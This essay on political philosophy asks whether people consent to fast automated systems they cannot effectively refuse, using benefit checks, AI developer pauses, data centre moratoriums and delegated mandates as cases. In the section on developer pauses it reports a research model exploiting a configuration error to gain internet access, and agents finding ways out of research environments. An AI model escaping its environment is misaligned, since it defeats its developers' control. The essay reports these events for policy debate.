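However, being unable to ask for consent is not the same as having it. Doctors who operate on an unconscious patient can justify it because waiting would have harmed her, but they don't claim that she agreed. A government can use the same justification when it has no time to ask, but not when it had the time and money to ask and chose not to.

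A society's unwillingness to pay for a way to refuse is also a poor guide to whether people can refuse. A charity may pay for a telephone line, or an office may still accept paper forms because nobody got round to abolishing them. People in a society also rarely agree on what to pay for. The taxpayers who save money when an agency closes its manual process may never have needed it, while the people who relied on it may be too few to win a vote. It is more accurate to ask first whether the people affected can effectively refuse and then, if they can't, who decided that they shouldn't be able to.

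### Objections

Democracy has never guaranteed each citizen a personal veto. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes representative government as a solution to the impossibility of assembling all the citizens of a large country in one place, but one that replaced direct civic agency with "periodic, symbolic acts of consent". If democratic consent has never meant more than that, citizens have consented to a fast system approved by parliament as much as they have to the income tax.

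The argument survives this because effective refusal can belong to the public as a body, not only to each person separately. An outvoted citizen accepts a law partly because she can help repeal it while there is still something to save, and a collective refusal of a fast system needs to come in time too. If it can't, the public could still have given advance authorisation, which is consent to a rule or class of actions before any particular case arises, though that has its own difficulties. Some refusals can only be collective, as in Lubin and Beny's example of Indigenous data governance, where no individual's click can waive what belongs to a people. Collective refusal also has a drawback, because a community that can refuse for all its members can override a member who wanted to consent.

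A second objection is that citizens may knowingly choose speed. They may prefer a fast fraud check that makes some mistakes to a slow one that makes none, and regard expensive safeguards as a waste of their taxes. It would be rather high-handed to tell them that they had failed to consent because they declined to fund a way to refuse that they didn't want.

There is a lot of truth in this, but it is hard to tell a choice from a habit. Graeff (2026), in *The AI Bargain*, expects AI to play a far greater role in people's lives because it will be "just good enough that we won't give it up", rather than because most people will demand it. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, is more hopeful that people can refuse, and argues that AI will not become ubiquitous if enough of them don't engage with it. But she also notes how hard users find it to turn AI off in their email and search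 engines. If most people leave it on, it may be because they like it or because they have not found the setting to turn it off.

Scholars of privacy have had much the same dispute. Levinson and Pozen describe the "privacy paradox", in which consumers say they value privacy highly but sign it away. Some economists conclude that people don't really care about privacy, since they won't pay for it, while others conclude that the consent was defective. The behaviour fits both accounts, so telling them apart would require offering people an affordable alternative and seeing whether they took it. Citizens who keep a fast system when they could have had a slower one have chosen speed, and the objection succeeds in their case. But they could make that choice only because somebody had paid to make the slower system available.

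The majority's preference for speed is also a weaker justification when the errors affect other people. A voter who will never claim a benefit loses little by accepting a high error rate.

Economists will raise a third objection, that a right to refuse lets some people impose costs on others. One landowner who will not sell can hold up a railway, and one fraudster who can veto a check costs every honest taxpayer money. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the law's old answer to holdouts. Under a property rule, nobody may take what is yours unless you agree, while under a liability rule they may take it without asking if they compensate you. A liability rule suits fast systems because the system can act at once and its operator can pay for mistakes later.

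However, an operator who relies on a liability rule has stopped claiming consent. Calabresi and Melamed describe such a rule as allowing an "unconsented taking". The rule also requires actual compensation, and HMRC paid very little. Refusal can also be effective without being a veto. A claimant who can get a month's delay, or have a person look at her case before the money stops, has changed what happens to her without preventing HMRC from investigating anyone. The power to delay can still burden others, but the lack of it harmed the families who lost their payments by mistake.

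The hardest objection to answer is that governments that predate computers would also fail the argument's test for consent, so failing it doesn't show anything special about machines. If Hume was right, hardly any state has ever rested on the consent of its people. Levinson and Pozen regard his point as settled, and add that ratification by long-dead propertied white men is not a much more convincing basis for the American constitution.

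A defender of the argument could accept this and say that those governments lacked consent too. That is consistent, but it loses much of the argument's point, because the complaint would no longer be about fast systems. It seems better to compare the refusals each system allows. Older governments often gave people no formal way to refuse, but they could not prevent informal refusal. A farmer could hide grain from the tax collector, and a crowd could gather outside the magistrate's house before the order took effect. These refusals were risky and unfairly distributed, and some helped people avoid paying what they owed. They were still a real check, and automation can remove them without anybody deciding that it should. An agency that replaces a slow process with a fast one, and puts nothing in place of the refusals the slow one allowed, has made its rule less consensual, even if it was never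 very consensual.

### Legitimacy without consent

When consent becomes too burdensome, lawmakers can lower the standard for consent, or they can stop relying on it and regulate directly. Levinson and Pozen call the first "defining consent down" and find it the most common response. They prefer the second where consent is only a means to some other end and repeatedly fails to achieve it. They argue that sex without consent would be barbaric, but that a legal system could protect people's data almost entirely through prohibitions and requirements, and might do it better than it does now.

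Political consent may be more like sexual consent for some decisions and more like consent in data protection for others. Few people care about consenting to a parking charge for its own sake, but many care about who has the right to rule them. Philosophers have offered several accounts of that right that don't require actual consent, and these imply different requirements for a fast system.

#### Authority as a service

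Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority exists to serve the people subject to it. Someone normally has authority over you if following their instructions is likely to help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than working things out for yourself would. Their instructions then replace your own judgment, because you would lose the benefit if you weighed everything up again each time.

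Collision-avoidance systems in aircraft fit this account closely. In July 2002, as two planes approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany, the system instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed his instruction. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The pilots had excellent reasons to follow the system's instructions, and those reasons did not depend on anybody's consent.

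On Raz's view, though, authority varies with the person and the subject. An expert pharmacologist might have no duty to defer to the government about the safety of drugs, although most other people would. Similarly, a mother who has never left Leeds is a better source than an airline database on where she lives. Raz also held, in later work, that people must be able to know that an authority meets the test, and that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Before deferring to a fast system, people would therefore need access to a record showing that it gets good results in cases like theirs as well as on average.

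Raz's account also leaves out the cases where machine speed causes the most trouble, because it covers only directives, which people can follow or ignore. Lazar argues that theories of this kind are incomplete because they don't cover Pre-Emptopolis, where nobody issues orders but the designers still have enormous power. A suspended payment likewise happens to a family without giving them an instruction they could do well or badly by following.

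#### Consent that people ought to give

David Estlund's theory of normative consent, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), starts from the common view that a "yes" given under threat is void. Estlund argued that a "no" can also be void, if refusing is wrong. Imagine a plane has crashed and a flight attendant starts directing the survivors to help the injured. One passenger refuses to accept her authority. On Estlund's view, he ought to have accepted it, so his refusal is void and he is under her authority anyway.

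The example is attractive here because it involves a fast-moving emergency. Estlund's critics reply that the passenger's duty is to help the injured, and that he has this duty whether or not we imagine him consenting to the attendant's authority. Estlund can answer that the survivors need someone to coordinate them and the attendant is the obvious person. But her authority is easy to accept because everyone can see the emergency and what she is doing about it, and because her authority will end when the ambulances arrive.

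To meet this test, a fast system would need a task so urgent or important that people would be wrong to refuse it, and terms they would also be wrong to refuse. A claimant may well be wrong to refuse all checks on her eligibility, but it is hard to see why she would be wrong to refuse one that stops the money before she can answer. Somebody also has to judge which refusals are wrong, and if the agency does, normative consent has the same weakness as Pitkin's hypothetical consent.

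#### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this condition domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that power does not dominate people who can effectively contest its use, whether or not they consented to it. *On the People's Terms* (2012) adds that citizens must share equally in controlling the state. They should be able to see an unwelcome decision as bad luck rather than as the imposition of someone else's will.

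Accuracy alone would not satisfy Pettit. Even a system that made no mistakes would resemble the kindly master if its operator could change it at will. People would need somewhere to contest what it did, with the power to change the outcome, and poor people would need to be able to use it as easily as rich ones. All of that costs money, so Pettit's theory requires spending just as the consent argument does. It may even require more, because it calls for continuing control where a consent theorist might settle for a single agreement.

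Lazar shares many of Pettit's concerns but does not adopt this theory. He thinks that eliminating every possibility of wrongful interference is neither possible nor desirable, and that "domination" combines several complaints that are clearer when separated. He would rather reduce the risk of interference and deal separately with people's equality and their collective control over their lives. This approach is easier to apply to software, which nobody can make perfectly safe, but it leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

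#### Justification by results

A simpler test is whether the system makes people better off. Defenders of this view, such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, see political procedures as tools and would choose whichever one best protects people's rights and welfare. They can ask why a patient should die so that everyone else can have an equal say. This objection is powerful when seconds matter and nobody disputes the goal, so a collision-avoidance system needs hardly any defence beyond its results.

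Lazar replies that good results don't answer everyone's complaint. Suppose one person governs three others well. If nothing obliges her to continue, they still risk her stopping. If she alone decides what counts as governing well, and they disagree but can't influence her, she is treating them as inferiors. His real example is Facebook's Oversight Board. Its decisions about which posts to remove often seem reasonable, and he finds its procedures impeccable, but it has its powers because Facebook unilaterally decided to create it. He allows that a grave emergency may justify unaccountable power. Outside emergencies, he argues, if we can remove the objection to such power without unreasonable sacrifice, we shouldn't override it.

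A results test also requires someone to compare what the system did with what would have happened without it, and to choose whose losses to count. The Child Benefit checks were a success by HMRC's own estimate of its savings, but not by the share of families whose payments were suspended and who turned out to be eligible. Better data would not settle which figure matters more.

### User consent and the freedom to leave

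Companies, unlike tax offices, can answer that their users agreed to the terms and can leave whenever they like. Blockchain Commons, which promotes computing that users control themselves, regards consent without the freedom to leave as coercion. On this view, a company can make a fast private system legitimate by making it easy to quit.

Lazar's account gives several reasons to doubt this. He calls the online platforms and AI systems through which people now deal with one another "algorithmic intermediaries", and thinks people will not give them up because the benefits are too great. These systems have become an inescapable part of social life, so staying is little evidence that people accept the rules. Leaving also doesn't change the rules for those who remain. Such a system is valuable because it connects people on a large scale, so someone with the technical skill to escape it gains privately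 or joins a small subculture, while everyone else goes on as before.

Lazar's more basic reason is that the companies govern, by which he means that they settle on a community's norms, put them into practice and enforce them. His example is AI developers training chatbots to follow a set of principles. He argues that the real target of this training is the user, whose options it removes, although people usually describe it as a way of governing the model. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its chatbot Claude combined the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service and gave no order of priority, which left the weighing to the model. A user who dislikes the result can switch to a rival chatbot, but another company will have chosen the principles that one follows.

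Lazar argues that authority over a community has to come from that community through democratic procedures, and that millions of separate clicks are not such a procedure. A Daily Maverick columnist likewise argues, more bluntly, that if a system shapes the lives of billions, the public has a legitimate claim on how it is governed.

Lazar may underrate exit a little. Companies do change their rules when enough customers leave, and they have less power over a user who can take her data with her. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) suggests a limit, since the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics. Easy exit also doesn't help people affected by a system they don't use, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer uses software to sort applications.

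Democratic authorisation has problems too. It takes time, so it can cover the rules of a fast system but not its individual actions. Lazar says that even people who chose not to take part in the democratic process implicitly authorised its result, if they could have taken part. This is close to the tacit consent that Hume ridiculed, and it is persuasive only if taking part was a realistic option and could have made a difference.

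### The claim in a narrower form

The argument shows at most that a society that won't pay for refusal lacks one ground for its right to govern, and only over one part of what it does. A government whose software assesses benefit claims too quickly for anyone to object may still have been properly elected, and the software's results or the service it provides may justify its use. The word "society" is also too broad, because the argument concerns particular systems and the people they affect rather than a whole country.

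A narrower claim survives, which is that nobody should cite people's consent to what a fast system does unless those people, or the public acting for them, can effectively refuse either the system's actions or the mandate under which it acts. The means of refusal must work in practice, including when more than a handful of people use it, and must not burden them so heavily that few can use it. Anyone who could have provided such a means at a reasonable cost, and did not, also owes the people affected an explanation.

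How much it is reasonable to spend on a means of refusal depends on what people stand to lose. A skip button is enough for a music service that picks the next song, but an agency that can cut off a family's income needs much more, perhaps including trained staff who are idle when nothing goes wrong. No public can afford every means of refusal that somebody might want, so it has to choose which to fund, and some fast systems will run without one.

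Operators can still defend these systems honestly. HMRC could say that Parliament authorised the travel data checks, that the claimants did not agree to them and could not have declined, and that it believes the savings justify the mistakes. People could then debate that judgement, which is harder to do while officials are talking about consent.

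## What refusal costs and who pays

People who want to be able to refuse a fast system may have to accept delay and pay for trained reviewers, a fallback and the means to reverse what the system has done. They may also give up some of its benefits and fall behind rivals who do not wait. The people who refuse do not always bear these losses and expenses, and operators can often pass their share of the expense on to customers or taxpayers.

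| Cost | Example | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A claimant waits while someone checks her case | The refuser if her money stops in the meantime, otherwise the taxpayer or operator |
| Trained reviewers | Staff who understand the case and can overrule the software | The operator, then its customers or taxpayers |
| Fallback | A paper process that runs alongside the software | The operator or taxpayer, or the refuser if nobody keeps one |
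| Means of reversal | Back pay, cancelled trades, records of the earlier state | The operator, or third parties who had relied on the action |
| Benefits forgone | Fraud that continues, a treatment that arrives late | Mostly third parties |
| Ground lost to rivals | Customers who move to a company that did not wait | The operator and its investors, or a whole country |

HMRC's reform of its Child Benefit checks moved the cost of delay from eligible families to taxpayers. Claimants now have a month to reply, and during that month HMRC keeps paying some people who really have moved abroad. A treasury can bear this cost more easily than a family without savings can.

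Texas had to improvise a manual permit process in the autumn of 2026, after its governor ordered environmental regulators to stop issuing permits for data centres, which house the computers that run AI. According to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still being approved. The agency suspended those permits, then shut down its entire automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review. Builders unconnected to data centres presumably had to file on paper too.

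Forgone benefits are easy to overlook because the people who lose them often never find out. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slower AI development delays a cure by three years, the people harmed are the patients who die in those years, and nobody can identify them in advance.

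### When the refuser pays alone

Medical researchers and app developers both let people withdraw, but the burden of withdrawal falls on different parties. Kane (2026) notes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that participants in nearly all studies can revoke their consent at any time. The researcher then has to manage without their data. But someone who gives up her smartphone to protect her privacy may lose touch with her community, while app developers barely notice. She could instead turn off location tracking in one app, but her ride-hailing app would still track her.

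Suppose a manual process costs €1 million a year and a million people use the service. If everyone shares the cost, each person pays €1. If only the thousand people who choose the manual process pay for it, each pays €1,000, and most will give it up. The charge then rises for the few who remain, and before long the operator can close the process for lack of demand. People who never use it may resent paying their euro, but they are buying the same option as everyone else and may need it one day.

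The Empty Chair Series' *Can We Still Stop?*, an unsigned essay, applies this reasoning to organisations. Organisations that adopt AI become faster and cheaper, so one that stops using it is at a disadvantage unless a shared and enforced rule makes its competitors stop too. The essay correctly identifies why individual refusals so rarely have a wider effect, but it goes too far in comparing the spread of AI to gravity, because people have blocked some of it.

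### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An operator wants a fast system to take an action that might cause an irreversible loss of €100 million. Waiting costs €200,000 a day for 10 days, and a fallback to keep the service running costs €1 million. Refusal therefore costs

10 × €200,000 + €1,000,000 = €3,000,000

If refusing is certain to prevent the loss, and *p* is the chance that the loss would otherwise happen, refusal pays for itself when

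*p* × €100 million > €3 million, or *p* > 3%

The threshold depends on the assumptions. It rises to 6% if refusing prevents the loss only half the time. An operator that already has a fallback pays only for the wait, so its threshold is 2%. If people could decide in one day instead of ten, refusal would cost €1.2 million and the threshold would fall to 1.2%.

It also matters who would bear the loss. Suppose the operator would bear only €10 million of the €100 million, and the public the rest. The operator would then refuse only if the chance of the loss were above 30%. At a 10% chance, society as a whole should spend €3 million to avoid an expected loss of €10 million, but the operator's own expected loss is only €1 million, so it goes ahead. To change its decision, someone would have to pay for the wait or make the operator liable for the full amount.

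If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is €1 million, so refusing costs three times what it saves, and a cost-benefit analyst would go ahead. But if consent requires effective refusal, people may still need a way to say no. A patient may decline an operation with excellent odds because it is her body and she has to live with the result. The analyst's calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses but leaves out whose decision it is. The 1% estimate also usually comes from the operator, and if the true figure is 4%, the people who wanted to refuse were right even by the analyst's standard.

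The argument requires that people be *able* to refuse, which may cost less than actually refusing. They need the €1 million fallback whether or not they refuse. But if they also need the ten days to decide, the other €2 million is due even when they say yes.

The demand becomes unreasonable when the chance of the loss is low enough. If it is one in 10,000, the expected loss is €10,000, and refusal costs 300 times as much. Somebody has to pay that €3 million, perhaps out of a hospital's budget. Waiting may also do irreversible harm, for example if the action would deliver medicine to people who cannot survive ten days without it. They haven't consented to the delay, just as the others haven't consented to the risk. People have a good claim to refuse even when the chance of loss is below the break-even point, if they would bear the loss themselves and many others can share the cost of waiting.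 The claim weakens as that cost falls on fewer people who are less able to bear it.

### Developers that paused

Two leading AI developers lost time to their own delays in 2026. OpenAI halted development of its models twice in three months, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The first halt followed the July attack on Hugging Face. The second came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

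Anthropic paused some of its training over the summer and announced a longer delay on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* (Sambad English) reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

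It is hard to tell what this cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but he is not a neutral judge. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation less than two weeks earlier. Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little or even help it, but one day's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence.

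These pauses gave the public no power to refuse. Each company decided when to stop, which work to stop and when to start again. OpenAI disclosed its October restart on the 23rd, more than three weeks later (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anyone who first heard of it then was too late to object. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and said they had not verified that OpenAI had fixed them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", which ad hoc decisions cannot provide.

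The public also cannot rely on a company's promise to pause, because the company can rewrite it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that under its new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a similar change at OpenAI in 2025, a revision of its safety framework that might let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's November delay shows that a company may still pause voluntarily, but under both policies the public's protection depends partly on what a competitor does.

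Amodei now wants legislation that would take some of these decisions away from companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of this wait on itself. Regulators could also block training or deployment if the risks were unacceptable. Officials who answer to an elected government would hold these powers, so using them would be much closer to a public refusal than any company's pause.

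### Rivals who do not wait

Competition can make a refusal useless as well as burdensome. If a careful company declines to build a dangerous system and a careless competitor builds it six months later, the public still gets the system, but from a worse source. The same may be true of countries. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build the technology first. On this view, Americans who voted to stop would be handing the decision to a government they cannot vote out.

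Rodriguez points out that holding back for a week gives a company's rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So even if every company agrees that a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first. The argument does not assume that anyone is greedy or indifferent to risk.

But a rule that slowed everyone at once would remove much of the penalty for slowing down first. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter launched with 1,134 signatories (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They argued that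 the world does not yet have the option to slow down, and they asked for that option without demanding that anyone use it immediately.

Competitors who coordinate to hold back a product may be breaking the law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Each side must also be able to check what the other is doing, which is one reason he wants outside evaluators working inside the companies. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China has expressed concern that American calls for a slowdown are meant to stop it from catching up.

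How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down alone depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China.

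If every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay and China did not slow down at all, the United States would lose about a fifth of its lead. That loss seems tolerable, but it is only an estimate, because nobody has tried such a delay. Delaying a release also doesn't stop a rival from stealing the model beforehand. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already doing this. On present evidence, competition is a strong argument against one company stopping alone for long, but a considerably weaker one against a moderate slowdown that binds all American developers and comes with better security.

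President Trump rejects a slowdown of either kind. In late September he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. He had agreed with President Xi that week to share information about AI dangers, so he does not oppose all coordination. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 needed to override a veto. Voters elected the president too, and a veto is a legitimate use of his office, but it means that a large majority who want AI to slow down may be unable to slow it for another two years.

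### Refusing data centres

Local voters have had far more success against data centres. A data centre takes a long time to plan and build, so a town can refuse one before construction starts. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Councils have also declared moratoriums, which give residents more time to deliberate before anything becomes irreversible. Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day moratorium in December. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026) reports that the Georgia city extended its own by a year.

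Aurora, Colorado, shows what such a refusal can achieve. Its council rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October, then passed one unanimously on 23 November after months of protest. The same evening, the mayor announced that a developer had abandoned plans for a 500-megawatt data centre, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026). The city gave up whatever jobs and revenue the project would have brought, but avoided up to $39 million in tax rebates. Within days, residents learned that Microsoft had applied, hours before the moratorium took effect, to build another data centre.

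Accepting a data centre also has costs, which fall unevenly. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a Cornell University study in which rising energy costs associated with data centres fell hardest on lower-income rural households. Developers may offer a town money in return through a community benefits agreement. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, a local group said residents had two days to read a $20 million agreement before the council was due to vote, according to rawveg's *The Cost of Yes*. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) favours such agreements because communities can enforce them, but warns that they depend on bargaining power, and some communities have much less of it than others.

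When a town turns away a data centre, the developer may build it in a place with less bargaining power. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, and existing data centres can charge higher rents when new ones are harder to build, so a local refusal may leave the largest operators better off. Refusal also gives nobody a say over what AI systems do. A resident of Aurora who helped stop a data centre can still lose a job to software running in another state.

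Texas tried a refusal on a larger scale, but it did less than it appeared to. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes two pauses that news reports had confused. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to connect to the state's electricity grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving large new connections. On 21 September, he also halted environmental permits until ERCOT finished the audit. Regulators were issuing permits again by 16 November, although ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one permit went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project.

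The grid pause mattered more, because a data centre with a permit still needs electricity. By 28 November there was no public sign that the pause had ended. Much of what it held up might never have been built anyway. The queue held more than 1,800 projects totalling over 474 gigawatts, about five times Texas's record peak demand, and the head of the state's utility commission had said in June that a lot of that demand would not come.

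Residents had protested against data centres all year, but Abbott decided when the permit pause began, and his office gave notice ending it before anyone had published the findings. He lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed stricter laws. A moratorium she had campaigned on would have a better claim to Texans' consent than Abbott's orders did, but SpaceX will have had its permit for two months by the time she takes office in January.

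## Consent given in advance through rules and mandates

Texans could argue about data centres for months because a data centre takes years to build. Software may act in a second, but people can take as long as they need to agree beforehand on the rules it applies. Advance authorisation of this kind is the strongest answer to the problem of speed. It is also familiar, because legislatures have long written rules for officials to apply later.

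Suppose a river authority wants software to operate the gates that divert floodwater onto farmland before it reaches a town. The gates have to open within minutes, often at night, so there is no time to consult the farmers while the river is rising, but the authority can consult them the summer before.

### From a purpose to an expiry date

The authority first defines a purpose and a scope, for example that the software may flood eleven named fields to keep water out of the town's houses. Refusal is least disruptive at this step, because nobody has built the system or come to rely on it. The farmers can reject the whole scheme or have a field removed from it.

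The authority then sets limits. It must keep the gates shut until the river reaches a stated height and whenever anyone is in the fields, and it must pay for lost crops. Farmers who cannot stop the scheme may still be able to refuse its terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides what an AI agent may do into rights over data, inferences, tools and actions. The division is useful because people can grant one right and withhold another. A farmer might let the software read the moisture sensors in his soil but not use the readings to estimate his income.

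Naming a responsible office tells people where to send a refusal. A farmer whose cows are stuck in a field needs to know whom to ring, and whoever answers needs the power to keep the gates shut. The authority also has to publish the mandate. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that public documents about AI agents routinely describe an agent's tools and activity records but seldom make clear who can stop an action, judge it or repair the damage. These safeguards may exist, but outsiders cannot use them without knowing about them.

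After each flood, the office compares what the software did with what the farmers agreed to, and the farmers can press for changes. While the mandate lasts, the farmers have to win support to stop the scheme, but once it expires, the scheme's supporters have to win support to continue it.

### Central banks

Central banks are the best-known example of a mandate that lets experts act without seeking approval for each decision. The Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Bank the objectives of maintaining price stability and, subject to that, supporting the government's economic policy. The Treasury defines price stability, currently as 2% inflation, and must restate the definition at least once a year. A committee of nine sets interest rates, normally eight times a year. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the chancellor.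 In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can overrule the committee, but its order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days.

This arrangement exists mostly because governments are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later, and only in small part because of speed. Voters may reasonably want someone else to be able to refuse. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that delegating this power is acceptable only if the public can check performance against a clear objective and elected politicians still make the big choices about values and about who gains and who loses. Critics answer that interest rates always help some people at others' expense. A rise hurts a family with a large mortgage and helps a pensioner with savings, and no mandate settles how to weigh the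 two.

How easily the public can take a mandate back also matters. In 1977 Congress told the US Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices but gave no figure, and the Fed chose its own 2% inflation target in 2012. Congress can change that mandate with an ordinary law. The European Central Bank's mandate is in the EU treaties, and every member state would have to agree to amend them, so voters in a single country have no practical way to withdraw it.

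Software differs from a central bank in two ways that weaken the comparison. A committee that meets eight times a year gives people about six weeks to criticise each decision before the next, but software might make a million decisions between annual reviews. Central bankers also have jobs and reputations to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that engineers can alter or restrict a machine, but institutions cannot make it bear the consequences of its acts as they can a person. A mandate for software therefore has to name people who will bear those consequences.

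### How much a legislature may hand over

Courts have long had to decide when a legislature has delegated so much that it has stopped legislating. The US Supreme Court held in 1928 that Congress may delegate if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Court has struck down delegations for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. One let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for almost any industry. Since then the Court has accepted mandates as loose as regulating in the "public interest". In June 2025 it upheld, by six votes to three, a scheme in which a federal agency sets the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The Court has been stricter about questions of great economic and political importance. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authorisation from Congress to decide them.

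European law is more demanding on paper. Germany's constitution requires a statute to specify the content, purpose and extent of any power it grants to make regulations. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators may let the European Commission supplement or amend only the non-essential parts of a law. They must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. They can also keep the right to revoke it or block a particular use of it.

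These limits exist because a vague mandate passes the real decision to whoever interprets it. If the river authority tells its software to "minimise damage", somebody has to decide how to measure damage. If that person uses property values, the software will flood the poorest street first, even though nobody voted for that.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning fits comfortably within American law on delegation because the software needs a precisely stated objective, which is more intelligible than "the public interest". They are right about the precision, but the agency's engineers may have written the objective, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that an agency cannot make an unlawfully broad delegation lawful by choosing limits for itself. Similarly, a precise objective helps show that people agreed to it only if they or their representatives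 chose it, or at least saw it in time to object.

Delegated power can also be harder to take back than to give. Congress can delegate a power to the executive with a simple majority and the president's signature. It once kept the right to cancel some executive decisions by a vote of one chamber, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 1983. Congress now has to pass a new law, and if the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

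### The cases nobody foresaw

Even a careful mandate leaves some cases unsettled. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that they had not only failed to foresee this case but also had not decided how much they cared about quiet in the park compared with children's pleasure, because nothing had made them choose.

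A law against theft covers many thefts that its drafters never imagined, and most new cases resemble old ones closely enough for the old agreement to cover them. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an AI agent will decide in 2026. Still, some cases will be too different for the old agreement to cover, and there can be many of them when a system makes a great many decisions.

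Suppose the people who wrote a mandate foresaw 99.9% of the kinds of case that arise, and the system makes one million decisions:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

The remaining 1,000 decisions may fit the wording of the mandate, and a court might uphold them, but nobody authorised them in substance. A small office could review all these unforeseen cases if the million decisions were spread over a year, since that is about four cases each working day, but no office could do so if the decisions were all made within an hour.

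Unforeseen cases tend to affect people whose lives differ from those the rule's drafters had in mind, such as the Northern Ireland families who flew out of one airport and came home by road. A rule that suits 99.9% of a country can still fail almost everyone in a small part of it.

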